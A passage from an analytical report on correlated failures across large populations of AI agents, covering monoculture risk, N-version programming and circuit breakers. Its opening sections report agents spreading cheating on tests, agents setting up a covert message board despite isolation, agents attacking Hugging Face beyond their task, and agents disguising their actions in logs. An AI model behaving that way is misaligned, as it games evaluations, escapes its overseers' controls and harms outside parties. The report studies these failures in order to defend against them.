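Warnings from honest agents were less effective against cheating than against mind viruses. In the networks, warnings kept cheating at 12 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without them. When the record showed that a cheat had already been accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. The difference makes sense, because a mind virus distracts an agent from its task while a cheat helps to complete it. Among personal agents, the equivalent might be a shared list of successful refund requests that includes a false claim of damage. An agent trying to get its user's money back would have a reason to copy that claim.

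Agents can also adopt harmful plans that they would almost never think of themselves. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on 20 tasks. The systems did something prohibited in 0 to 5 per cent of ordinary runs, but in 40 to 95 per cent of runs that began partway through another agent's harmful work. The researchers produced this unfinished work with a modified model and inserted it themselves, so they measured how easily an agent adopts a plan but did not observe a cascade.

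### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from message logs and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them turned a shared software store into a message board. Roughly 700 of those joined the attack, mainly to learn how to cheat on the test.

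The incident began with a problem common to many agents. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, many of them in the same software store. OpenAI had replaced the store on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board, but agents were leaving one another messages again by 8 July. That evening another agent, unaware of those messages, started what became the main board.

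The next events look more like spread. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on the main board. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another repeated the attack and posted the result. The share of agents on the board that took part then rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group. Since hundreds of agents read the same board, one post could influence many of them at once, as a news page would.

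In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation infers that when one copy of a model misbehaves in a particular situation, other copies are likely to do the same. They might copy one another, or all react to something in a shared environment, such as a popular website. Testing a single agent would not show how a large group behaves.

Anderson cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence. He also notes that OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test and used models that refused fewer hacking requests. Unlike personal agents, these agents were all working on the same test, and some had budgets that let them run for days.

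Anderson also has reservations about Papadopoulos and colleagues' finding that mind viruses are easy to stop. The finding could mean that realistic spread is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face somewhat supports that reading, because nobody designed its messages to spread.

### Telling a cascade from a common source

Suppose a million agents withdrew money from Bank X because of a false report. The times of the withdrawals would help an investigator work out how the report reached them. If all the agents read it directly, they would withdraw at a roughly constant rate from the start, for half an hour. If it spread from agent to agent and the number reached doubled every half hour, only a few would withdraw in the first hour and about half would withdraw in the last half hour.

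The curve of affected agents over time can be misleading, though. A false page that is climbing the search results reaches more agents every hour, which looks like a cascade even if no agent talks to another. Agents that saved a false claim to memory may act on it months apart, which looks like neither a cascade nor a simultaneous failure from a shared source.

The order of events is better evidence. In a pure cascade, every affected agent except the first must have seen another affected agent's words or actions before it failed. If thousands failed without any such contact, they probably had a common source. Vaid tested other explanations for why some agents had cheated before their neighbours. Being in a large team made no difference. But when agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

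An investigator could also compare the agents' wording. Agents that read the same page will tend to repeat its details, while a rumour that passes from agent to agent picks up changes that later agents inherit, and those changes could show who had copied whom. This wouldn't always work. The cheating agents in Vaid's first experiment all wrote original code, even though many had seen an example.

Agents may be unreliable sources on how a behaviour spread among them. The agent that started the main board in the Hugging Face incident apparently thought that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, and did not realise how far they had followed its example. Wu and colleagues note that agents gathering on one board is not enough to show whether they used a hidden channel, had the same inputs or found the board independently.

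Investigators also need good records to establish the order in which agents acted. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of individual actions because the transcripts didn't include them, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised. All of those records came from one company. To investigate a failure that affected Muse, Dots and OpenClaw, someone would need logs from Meta, OpenAI and thousands of private owners, many of whom may not have kept any.

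## Diversity as a defence

If agents fail together because they are alike, the obvious remedy is to make them less alike. Security specialists argued about the same remedy for computers in the 2000s, when nearly every personal computer ran Microsoft Windows.

### The case against Windows

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, made the best-known case for diversity. They cited an estimate that Windows had 94 per cent of the American consumer market, and argued roughly as follows:

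1. Computers that run the same software have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one works on nearly all.
2. Attackers favour large targets, so the dominant system draws most of the attacks.
3. Losses that come together do more damage than scattered ones, because they can stop services that a whole society needs.
4. People should therefore run a mixture of systems.

Identical spare computers do not give the protection that a mix of different systems does, because an attack that can reach the first computer can also reach the spare. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

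Critics attacked each step. Marcus Ranum, a security specialist, thought that computers were less alike than the first premise implies. In a 2005 mailing-list post, *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS*, he called the whole concept of a software monoculture "ridiculous". Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 paper, later partly agreed. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he pointed out that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, settings and updates.

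This objection is weaker for agents that all run on the same model, as Muse users' agents do. In the estimation test described earlier, the errors of copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.91.

The usual reply to the second premise is that attackers can aim at more than one target. According to an attendee's notes on a 2004 debate with Geer (cdevers, 2004, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security*), Microsoft's chief security strategist, Scott Charney, argued that if the world were split evenly between Windows and Linux, an attacker could write one attack for both or launch two at once. The Nimda worm somewhat supports Charney, since it could already spread through any of five separate flaws. But a second attack takes extra work and may fail. In Zscaler's test, only four of the 26 models bought the fake licence.

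Charney argued against the third premise with the example of Southwest Airlines, which flew only one type of plane. This made maintenance simpler and let any pilot fly any plane, and the airline accepted the risk that a regulator might ground its whole fleet. That may well be a sensible choice for one airline, partly because its passengers could fly with another if its fleet were grounded. If every airline flew the same plane, a grounding would stop air travel.

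People who accept all three premises can still disagree about how much diversity would be enough. Charney noted that the Slammer worm slowed the internet after infecting a tiny fraction of 1 per cent of its machines, and concluded that "we'd have to diversify operating systems not into two but into millions" (quoted in Fisher, 2004, *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*). Bradner (2004) thought the monoculture argument "accurate but irrelevant", because there were no more than about three operating systems to choose from. Geer, in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, cited research by Sean Gorman in which the danger rose sharply once one platform reached 43 per cent of the total.

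The number of models needed depends on how many simultaneous failures the rest of the system can withstand. In the earlier example, Bank X could survive about 328,000 withdrawals and still repay everyone else. If all million depositors' agents use one model and it misreads a notice, the bank fails. With two equally popular models, an error in one can still trigger 500,000 withdrawals, so capping each model's share at 50 per cent would not save the bank. With three, the figure is about 333,000, which is still slightly too many. With four it is 250,000, which the bank survives as long as no two models misread the same notice.

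### Making identical copies differ

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, thought that the debate had oversimplified the choice. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argue that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. Their reasoning is set out more fully in the report of a 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which wanted nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. The report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, considers three kinds of attack:

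- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how somebody set up a computer. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one good set-up for everyone. In a large and varied collection, somebody has almost certainly set up at least one machine badly.
- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, as Geer and colleagues feared.
- Trust attacks start from one compromised computer and use the trust that others place in it. Diversity makes these easier, because the attacker needs only one way in and has more kinds of flaw to choose from.

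Trust attacks can be a serious problem even when each computer is fairly safe. Geer calculated the risk for a company with 5,000 computers, where infecting one is enough to infect the rest. If each computer has probability x of being infected from outside, the company's risk is 1 − (1 − x)⁵⁰⁰⁰. The company's risk passes 50 per cent when x is about 1 in 7,200.

Birman and Schneider propose keeping the monoculture but randomly varying details that matter to attackers and not to users. A program keeps its code and data at numbered addresses in the computer's memory, and many attacks work by sending the program to an address where the attacker expects to find something useful. Address space randomisation puts the code and data at different addresses on different machines. The program still works, because its own references to memory match the new layout, but an attacker who guesses the wrong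 address will usually just crash it. Microsoft announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would include this kind of diversity (eWeek, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006).

Suppose a million computers each choose one of 256 layouts at random. An attack built for one layout would take over about 3,900 of them and might crash the other 996,000. Most owners would prefer a crash to a theft, but nearly a million simultaneous crashes would also be a common-mode failure, like the CrowdStrike outage. Schneider recognises that the method turns some break-ins into outages, and that this is a bad tradeoff for an air force that needs its computers during a battle.

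The protection also depends on the attacker not knowing the layout. *N-Variant Systems* describes a way to avoid relying on secrets. The system runs several variants of a program, built so that a given type of attack can't work on all of them, and detects the attack when the variants behave differently.

The nearest equivalent for personal agents might be to word each one's instructions differently or shuffle the order of its search results. This could stop an attack that depends on an exact phrase, but it would do little about a false refund deadline, which means the same thing however the agent's instructions are worded. Schneider describes a similar limit for ordinary software, where randomisation can't stop an attacker from misusing something an interface was designed to do.

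Identical copies also have an advantage over diverse systems, because a warning from one is relevant to all the others. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose that copies of a program watch for attacks and warn one another. A million identical agents could do the same for malicious pages, but at least one agent would have to detect each page, and a blind spot in the shared model could make them all miss it.

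### Do separately built programs fail separately?

Automated diversity changes the details of a program but keeps its design, including any mistakes in it. To guard against those mistakes, engineers can use N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. The system can be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

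Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

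Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some students had made the same mistake of forgetting that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. But a shared mistake didn't always produce shared failures. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles as if that were equivalent to comparing the angles, which is wrong, but this mistake made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

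Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that the experiment had used casual student work and too little testing, and that their own studies had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' studies that had published failure rates. They said they had deliberately kept the acceptance test short to avoid removing the faults they wanted to study. They also argued that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Their strongest evidence was a later NASA-led study of 20 programs, which reached the same conclusion and included one of the critics among its researchers.

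Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised an objection that deserves more credit than Knight and Leveson gave it. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority makes the same error, so versions that fail in different ways should not count as a failure of the system. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of an interceptor, but a personal agent can often stop and ask its user. If two models misread a notice about Bank X in different ways, their disagreement would at least show that something was wrong. Some railway signals in Sweden worked the same way, turning red when two programs disagreed.

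Voting still made failures much rarer in the experiment. According to the reply, the average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and the average group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the group's failure rate about 40-fold.

Designers of the most critical systems can't easily fix this by measuring the correlation between failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. A test would have to run for an impractically long time to produce enough joint failures to measure.

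### Some inputs are hard for everyone

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published an explanation of why programs written by people who never spoke to each other fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, and this alone is enough to make the programs fail together.

Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input. It is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. Two separate programs both fail on that input with probability θ × θ. Over all inputs,

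probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty adds joint failures, even if the programmers share no training, tools or habits.

Suppose 1 per cent of notices are confusing, and each model misreads a confusing notice with probability 0.1 but never misreads a clear one. Each model then misreads one notice in 1,000. Two models both misread 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of notices, or one in 10,000. This is 100 times the rate of one in a million that would result if their errors were independent.

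In this example, adding a model still helps, because only one notice in 100,000 is misread by all three. In the beta-factor model, a third checker would hardly have helped, because all the checkers shared one blind spot. The value of another model therefore depends on whether all models misread a confusing notice or only some do.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to versions built by different methods. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. This suggests pairing a language model with something unlike it. For example, before an agent moves money out of Bank X, an ordinary program could look the bank up in the regulator's list of failed banks. That list might be out of date, but the program can't misread an awkward sentence the way a language model can.

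### The experiment again, with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used AI agents to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment from the original specification (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the acceptance test, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

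Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in programs from different agent systems and in all three languages.

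Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they present as strong evidence for N-version programming. This drop overstates the benefit, because one very bad program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total for all 48, and two other programs can easily outvote it. Voting did much less to prevent failures from the common mistake. About 44 per cent of single programs failed at least once, and so did 32 per cent of the groups. The groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, roughly as many as a single program with the common mistake.

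In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on a much wider range of tasks, comprising 224 programming problems. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and had groups of the remaining programs vote. A single program solved 88 per cent of problems completely, and a group of five solved 91 per cent. That gain is 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

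They also compared different ways of varying the programs. The figures below give the share of the possible improvement that groups of five achieved.

| What varied | All five the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Using different models clearly helped, but changing the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that rewording agents' instructions would do little to protect them. Mixing models did not beat the best model. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, solved 97 per cent of problems in groups of three, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98 per cent. The comparisons matter more than the scores, because all of these models date from 2025 or earlier and current ones would probably solve most of the problems.

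### How far more models can lower the floor

The variance split from Ross and colleagues' study of AI traders shows which part of agents' error a mixture of models can remove. Let a be the share of an agent's error variance that comes from its model family, c the share common to all agents, and e the share specific to that agent, so that a + c + e = 1.

In a large population the individual parts average out. The part shared by everyone remains in full. The family parts partly cancel if they are unrelated to one another, and with k equally popular families only a/k of their variance is left. As a share of one agent's error variance, the correlation floor is therefore

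floor = c + a/k

If the families have unequal market shares, the sum of the squared shares replaces 1/k. Suppose a is 0.4, c is 0.2 and e is 0.4, and one agent's valuation of a used car is typically off by $1,000. The average valuation from a very large number of agents would then behave as follows.

| Population | Floor | Typical error of the average | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
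| One family | 0.60 | $775 | 1.7 |
| Three families with 68, 27 and 5 per cent of users | 0.42 | $644 | 2.4 |
| Four equal families | 0.30 | $548 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited equal families | 0.20 | $447 | 5 |

The unequal shares in the second row are the rough estimates for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from the first section. Three families of those sizes do slightly worse than two equal ones, which would have a floor of 0.40. Going from one family to four achieves three quarters of the reduction possible through model diversity, so a fifth or sixth family would add little.

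Now suppose all the agents read one price feed, which adds a shared error with twice the variance of a single agent's usual error. With one model family, the average is typically off by about $1,610. Splitting the agents equally among four families reduces this only to about $1,520. If they all used one model family but were split equally among four feeds, with unrelated errors of the same size, the typical error would fall to about $1,050.

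Diversity helps only at the layer where the cause of the failure enters. Using different models helps when a model misreads a source, but not when a feed is false and every model reads it correctly. Using different feeds helps in that case, but not against a malicious skill.

Ross and colleagues make the stronger claim that using models from more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated behaviour. They are right when every agent reads the same false source. For other errors, their evidence doesn't fully support the claim. Their panel of seven models was too small to rule out a modest effect of provider, and they never ran a market with a mixture of models.

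More importantly, they compared different models from the same provider, whereas the monoculture among personal agents consists of millions of copies of the same model. Replacing some copies with any other model could help even if the choice of provider makes no difference. Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that this helps, since mixing models nearly doubled the share of the possible improvement achieved.

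The shared part in their simulation also came from an unusual setup in which every trader started with the same cash and holdings, so traders on any model would run out of money or shares at similar times. Personal agents' users have different bank balances, which should make that part smaller. But the formula assumes that the family parts are unrelated, and the measured similarity between capable models suggests they are not. If they are related, adding families would lower the floor less than the table indicates.

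### Ten pages, one source

Adding sources may not add diversity, because sources that look separate can share an origin. Ten websites that copy one report about Bank X are still one source, like the copied post in the rumour example.

Knight and Leveson describe an early N-version experiment with the same weakness. Its programmers worked from three specifications, each in a different language, but one person had written all three, so the specifications' independence was "syntactic only". Another project used two independent specifications, and its engineers found mistakes by comparing them before anybody wrote the programs.

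An agent needs to count the separate origins of a claim rather than the pages that repeat it. To do that, it needs provenance, the record of where each piece of information first came from. For example, many pages might report that Bank X has frozen withdrawals but have only three origins between them: the bank's own notice, a regulator's statement and a reporter who tried to withdraw money. Without a record, an agent can look for clues that pages share an origin, such as links between them, their publication times and unusual phrases or errors they have in common. AI summaries make this harder because they can remove the shared wording but keep the claim. If an agent can't tell whether two pages have separate origins, it is safer to assume they don't.

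More origins aren't always better, since the regulator's statement may be more reliable for a single user than ten independent blogs. But if every agent relies on that statement, anyone who can alter it can mislead them all. It makes sense for agents to trust the regulator most and still check that the bank's own notice matches before doing something irreversible.

Having several sources protects a population of agents differently depending on whether each agent relies on one source or compares them all. If a third of the agents read each of three news sites, a false report on one site misleads a third of them. If every agent reads all three and acts only when two independent reports agree, the false report misleads none of them. However, waiting for a second report slows the agents' response when the news is true. Traders faced the same trade-off after the false AP report.

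Reading more pages also exposes an agent to more prompt injections. As in the trust attack, one bad page is enough, because checking a second site can expose a false statement but doesn't help once an injected instruction has taken control of the agent. It would therefore be safer to have separate models, without access to the user's accounts, each read one page and pass on only a short answer, such as whether the page says that withdrawals have stopped.

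### What diversity costs

Diversity can add weaknesses as well as spread them out. Schneier argues in his later essay that a network with two operating systems is open to attacks on either one. Similarly, if a household connects agents from two providers to one bank account, a thief needs to fool only one of them. If both agents must approve a payment, the thief has to fool both, but a fault in either can block a legitimate payment.

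Diversity also makes systems more expensive to maintain. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith points out that companies standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining their computers, and that many would have to rewrite their own applications for each extra system. Schneier thinks two systems would cost less than twice as much as one, because some of the expertise overlaps. But he also thinks experts can protect one system better than less expert staff can protect two. Skill developers would have a similar problem if they had to test each skill with every model, and some would probably test with only the most popular one.

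To diversify, some users may also have to accept a worse model. Suppose a million people use the best model, which fails each user with probability 0.0005 a day, and a tenth of that probability comes from failures that hit all its users at once (β = 0.1). If three quarters of them move in equal numbers to three other models with the same β but twice the failure rate, expected failures rise from 500 to 875 a day. But the largest joint failure then hits 250,000 people instead of a million, assuming that no two models fail together. Expected harm falls by about 56 per cent if the harm from each failure grows with the square of the number of people hit, but rises by 75 per cent if harm is proportional to that number.

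The worst problem may be that few people have a reason to switch to a less popular model. A depositor who switches accepts the model's extra mistakes but does almost nothing to protect Bank X, because 999,999 other depositors haven't switched. If the bank closes, that depositor is still affected. Ross and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem shows that the same conflict can arise between just two firms.

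The history of Windows is discouraging. Two years after the 2003 paper, Geer saw no great rush to diversify, although he thought the argument was as valid as ever. The US Department of Homeland Security had more than 200,000 desktop computers, all running Microsoft software. The following year, eWeek reported that the economic benefits of standardising still outweighed the security concerns.

Checking several sources is easier to sell than diversity of models, because it protects an agent's own user from a false report whatever other agents do. Diversity of models mostly protects other people, so somebody with wider responsibilities would have to pay for it or require it. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to start with their own purchases and with critical industries. Charney objected to this as "forced diversity" that would stop the market from choosing the best product. His objection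 is stronger for consumers choosing an assistant than for a few services whose joint failure could close a bank. A bank regulator could, for example, require payment services to have a second, unrelated model approve large withdrawals by agents, while letting depositors choose any agent.

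## Circuit breakers: halts, delays and staged release

Diversity has to be in place before anything goes wrong, and it requires enough people to choose a less popular model. A circuit breaker limits the damage once a warning sign appears, and users can all keep the model they like best. It can stop, slow or limit what many agents do, and it needs five parts:

- a signal that somebody measures
- a threshold at which the signal counts as a warning
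- an action, such as a halt or a delay
- somebody with the authority to take that action
- a rule for restarting

Stock markets have used circuit breakers since 1988, so their record is the best place to start.

### Market-wide halts

In the United States, common rules require the exchanges to stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. Trading in each share then restarts with an auction. A fall of 13 per cent stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends it for the day.

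The exchanges took a long time to settle on these thresholds. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and advisers from large trading and investment firms, gives the history. The first thresholds, introduced after the crash of October 1987, were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12 and 19 per cent. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. By 27 October 1997 the exchanges had raised the first threshold to 350 points, but that was only 4.54 per cent, and the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. That day the Dow reached the first threshold and trading stopped for half an hour. It resumed, then stopped for the day when the Dow reached the second. The exchanges later changed to percentages and made the lowest threshold 10 per cent, which was too high to stop the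 flash crash of 2010.

A threshold for agents could go out of date much faster. If a bank paused withdrawals whenever agents made 10,000 requests in an hour, the pause might never happen this year but happen every payday two years from now. A threshold set as a percentage of accounts would last longer.

After 1997 there were no more market-wide halts until March 2020, when the pandemic caused four in ten days.

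| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. Prices became less volatile soon after trading resumed, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the group compared the days with halts to less extreme days, so it can't show what would have happened without a halt.

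*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a stronger method, comparing changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison group. Prices were more volatile just after the market reopened, but the halts increased trading and brought buyers back to the shares that had fallen most. The study concludes that halts help to stabilise the market. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, is less convinced. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working as it approached the threshold, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts. The halts of March 2020 probably did little harm, but it is unclear how much they helped.

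They also revealed a practical weakness. The Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index had no automatic link to the halt, so its staff had to halt trading manually after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in that time. In the Bank X example, where 550 agents read the notice each second, a minute's delay would let about 33,000 more agents act.

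### Pausing one share at a time

US exchanges can also pause trading in a single share. Under a system called limit up-limit down, which the SEC approved in May 2012 according to its *Investor Bulletin*, each share has a band around its recent average price. For large companies, the band is 5 per cent either way for most of the day. If the best price on offer stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes.

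There were 1,278 such trading pauses on the morning of 24 August 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products were funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the quarter of funds that followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least. Funds were also more likely to pause if their trading volume had jumped or if many of the orders waiting to buy or sell them had disappeared.

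The pauses may have been partly a side effect of other safeguards. InvestmentNews reports that nearly half of the shares held by the funds didn't start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of measures meant to prevent a crash. Without prices for those shares, traders would have struggled to work out what the funds were worth. This can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracked the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, even though every Nasdaq share had opened on time.

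A similar problem could arise with agents. If Bank X blocked all agents from its website to protect itself from a rush, they could not read its denial of the rumour.

### The magnet effect

China introduced its own circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved 5 per cent, and for the day if it moved 7 per cent. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January. The World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016) reports that trading on 7 January lasted 14 minutes in total, and DW reports that the index reached the second threshold one minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said that the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit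 Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

One explanation is the magnet effect, in which traders rush to act before a halt and so bring it about. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how this could happen without panic. Investors can't sell during a halt if more bad news arrives, so they become less willing to hold shares as a halt gets closer. The price then falls until someone will accept the risk, which brings the market closer to the threshold and gives the remaining holders a stronger reason to sell.

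They tested the theory on trades in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, further falls became more likely and trading increased. The theory predicts this, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because a market close to the threshold has also just fallen a long way, which would probably make prices volatile even without a circuit breaker.

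The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. It pointed out that on all four days in March 2020 the index fell past 7 per cent after the halt and then stopped short of 13, which suggested that neither threshold was drawing prices towards it. Three of those halts are poor tests because they came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left little time for a rush to sell before the halt. The halt on 18 March is a fairer test because prices had been sliding for about two hours. Research by WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the four halts. That is better evidence against a rush, though the exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules.

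Studies of China suggest the opposite. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares that also had individual price ceilings. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the whole market was near a halt, but only a small group of shares had reached their ceilings. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes the overall evidence as mixed and inconsistent. Most of it concerns single shares or futures, because market-wide halts are rare.

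The design of the thresholds may explain much of the disagreement. In China, the second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first and shut the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry. The American rule of 1997 had the same two features, and the market also fell from the first threshold to the second. In March 2020, the American thresholds were six points apart, and the market never reached the second, which would have stopped trading for only 15 minutes. These are only a few cases, but they fit the theory. Chen recommends wider thresholds for more volatile markets, and signals that show directly whether a market has stopped working. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches a related theoretical conclusion, that a halt triggered by volatility attracts the price less than one triggered by the price itself.

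Personal agents would have a reason to act before a halt if it would take away something their users wanted. Suppose Bank X announced that it would suspend withdrawals once 200,000 customers had withdrawn their money. An agent that saw the count reach 150,000 should probably withdraw at once, even if it thought the bank was sound. Blocking a false web page doesn't create this incentive, because nobody loses anything by failing to read the page before it is blocked.

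Reid and colleagues, in their August 2026 report for the Australian government, recommend hiding the thresholds of circuit breakers that protect a shared resource, so agents can't exploit them. This might prevent a rush, but customers could reasonably object to a bank that can freeze their money under conditions it won't disclose.

### Reaching fewer agents before somebody notices

Suppose a feed that a million agents read develops a fault, and somebody finds and corrects it after two hours. The number of agents exposed depends on how often they read the feed and whether they all receive new material at once.

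| How the agents read the feed | Agents exposed after two hours |
|---|---|
| Once a day, at random times | About 83,000 |
| Once an hour | 1,000,000 |
| Once an hour, but only 1% receive new material in the first two hours | 10,000 |

Making agents check more often exposes 12 times as many of them, though most users would consider the change an improvement. Staged release, in which new material goes to a small group first, cuts the number exposed by a factor of 100.

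However, staged release reduces the number of people who might notice a fault. Suppose the fault harms one user in 1,000, and one in ten of those complains within two hours. A full release to a million agents would produce about 100 complaints, while a release to 10,000 would produce one, which a support team could easily miss. The provider therefore has to look for problems itself, for example by comparing the first group's errors with everyone else's. Reid and colleagues recommended something similar in 2025 for organisations that run their own agents, with tests that gradually increase the exposure to possible harm.

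Staging works well for new models, skills and software updates, because most users lose little by waiting a day. The exception is a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using. A pilot group also can't reveal a defect that stays hidden until something later triggers it, as one did for months in CrowdStrike's software. Staging the update that contained the trigger might still have limited the damage.

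News is harder to release in stages. If a provider gave 1 per cent of its users a true report about Bank X two hours early, those users could withdraw their money before everyone else. The provider could instead let all its agents read the report immediately but delay the actions they take in response.

Quarantine means cutting agents off from a source that has already gone wrong. A provider could block a false page from its search results, so that its agents would stop reading the page even if the publisher never corrected it. The quarantine would also have to cover stored copies of the page and any claims from it that agents had saved to memory.

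### Delays and limits

Reid and colleagues propose mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, so that companies and regulators have time to respond. How well this works depends on whether the delay is fixed or random.

Bank X, for example, can survive only about 328,000 withdrawals. Suppose each transfer had to wait exactly 24 hours. If the bank corrected a false notice within two hours and the agents cancelled their transfers, nobody would withdraw. But if the notice were true, the same withdrawals would go through at the same rate a day later.

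Suppose each agent waited a random time of up to 24 hours. About 73,000 would have withdrawn after two hours, and the bank would reach its limit after about eight hours instead of ten minutes. The random delay is slightly worse if the notice is false, but it gives the bank most of a working day to borrow money if the notice is true. A short fixed delay followed by a random one would provide some of each benefit.

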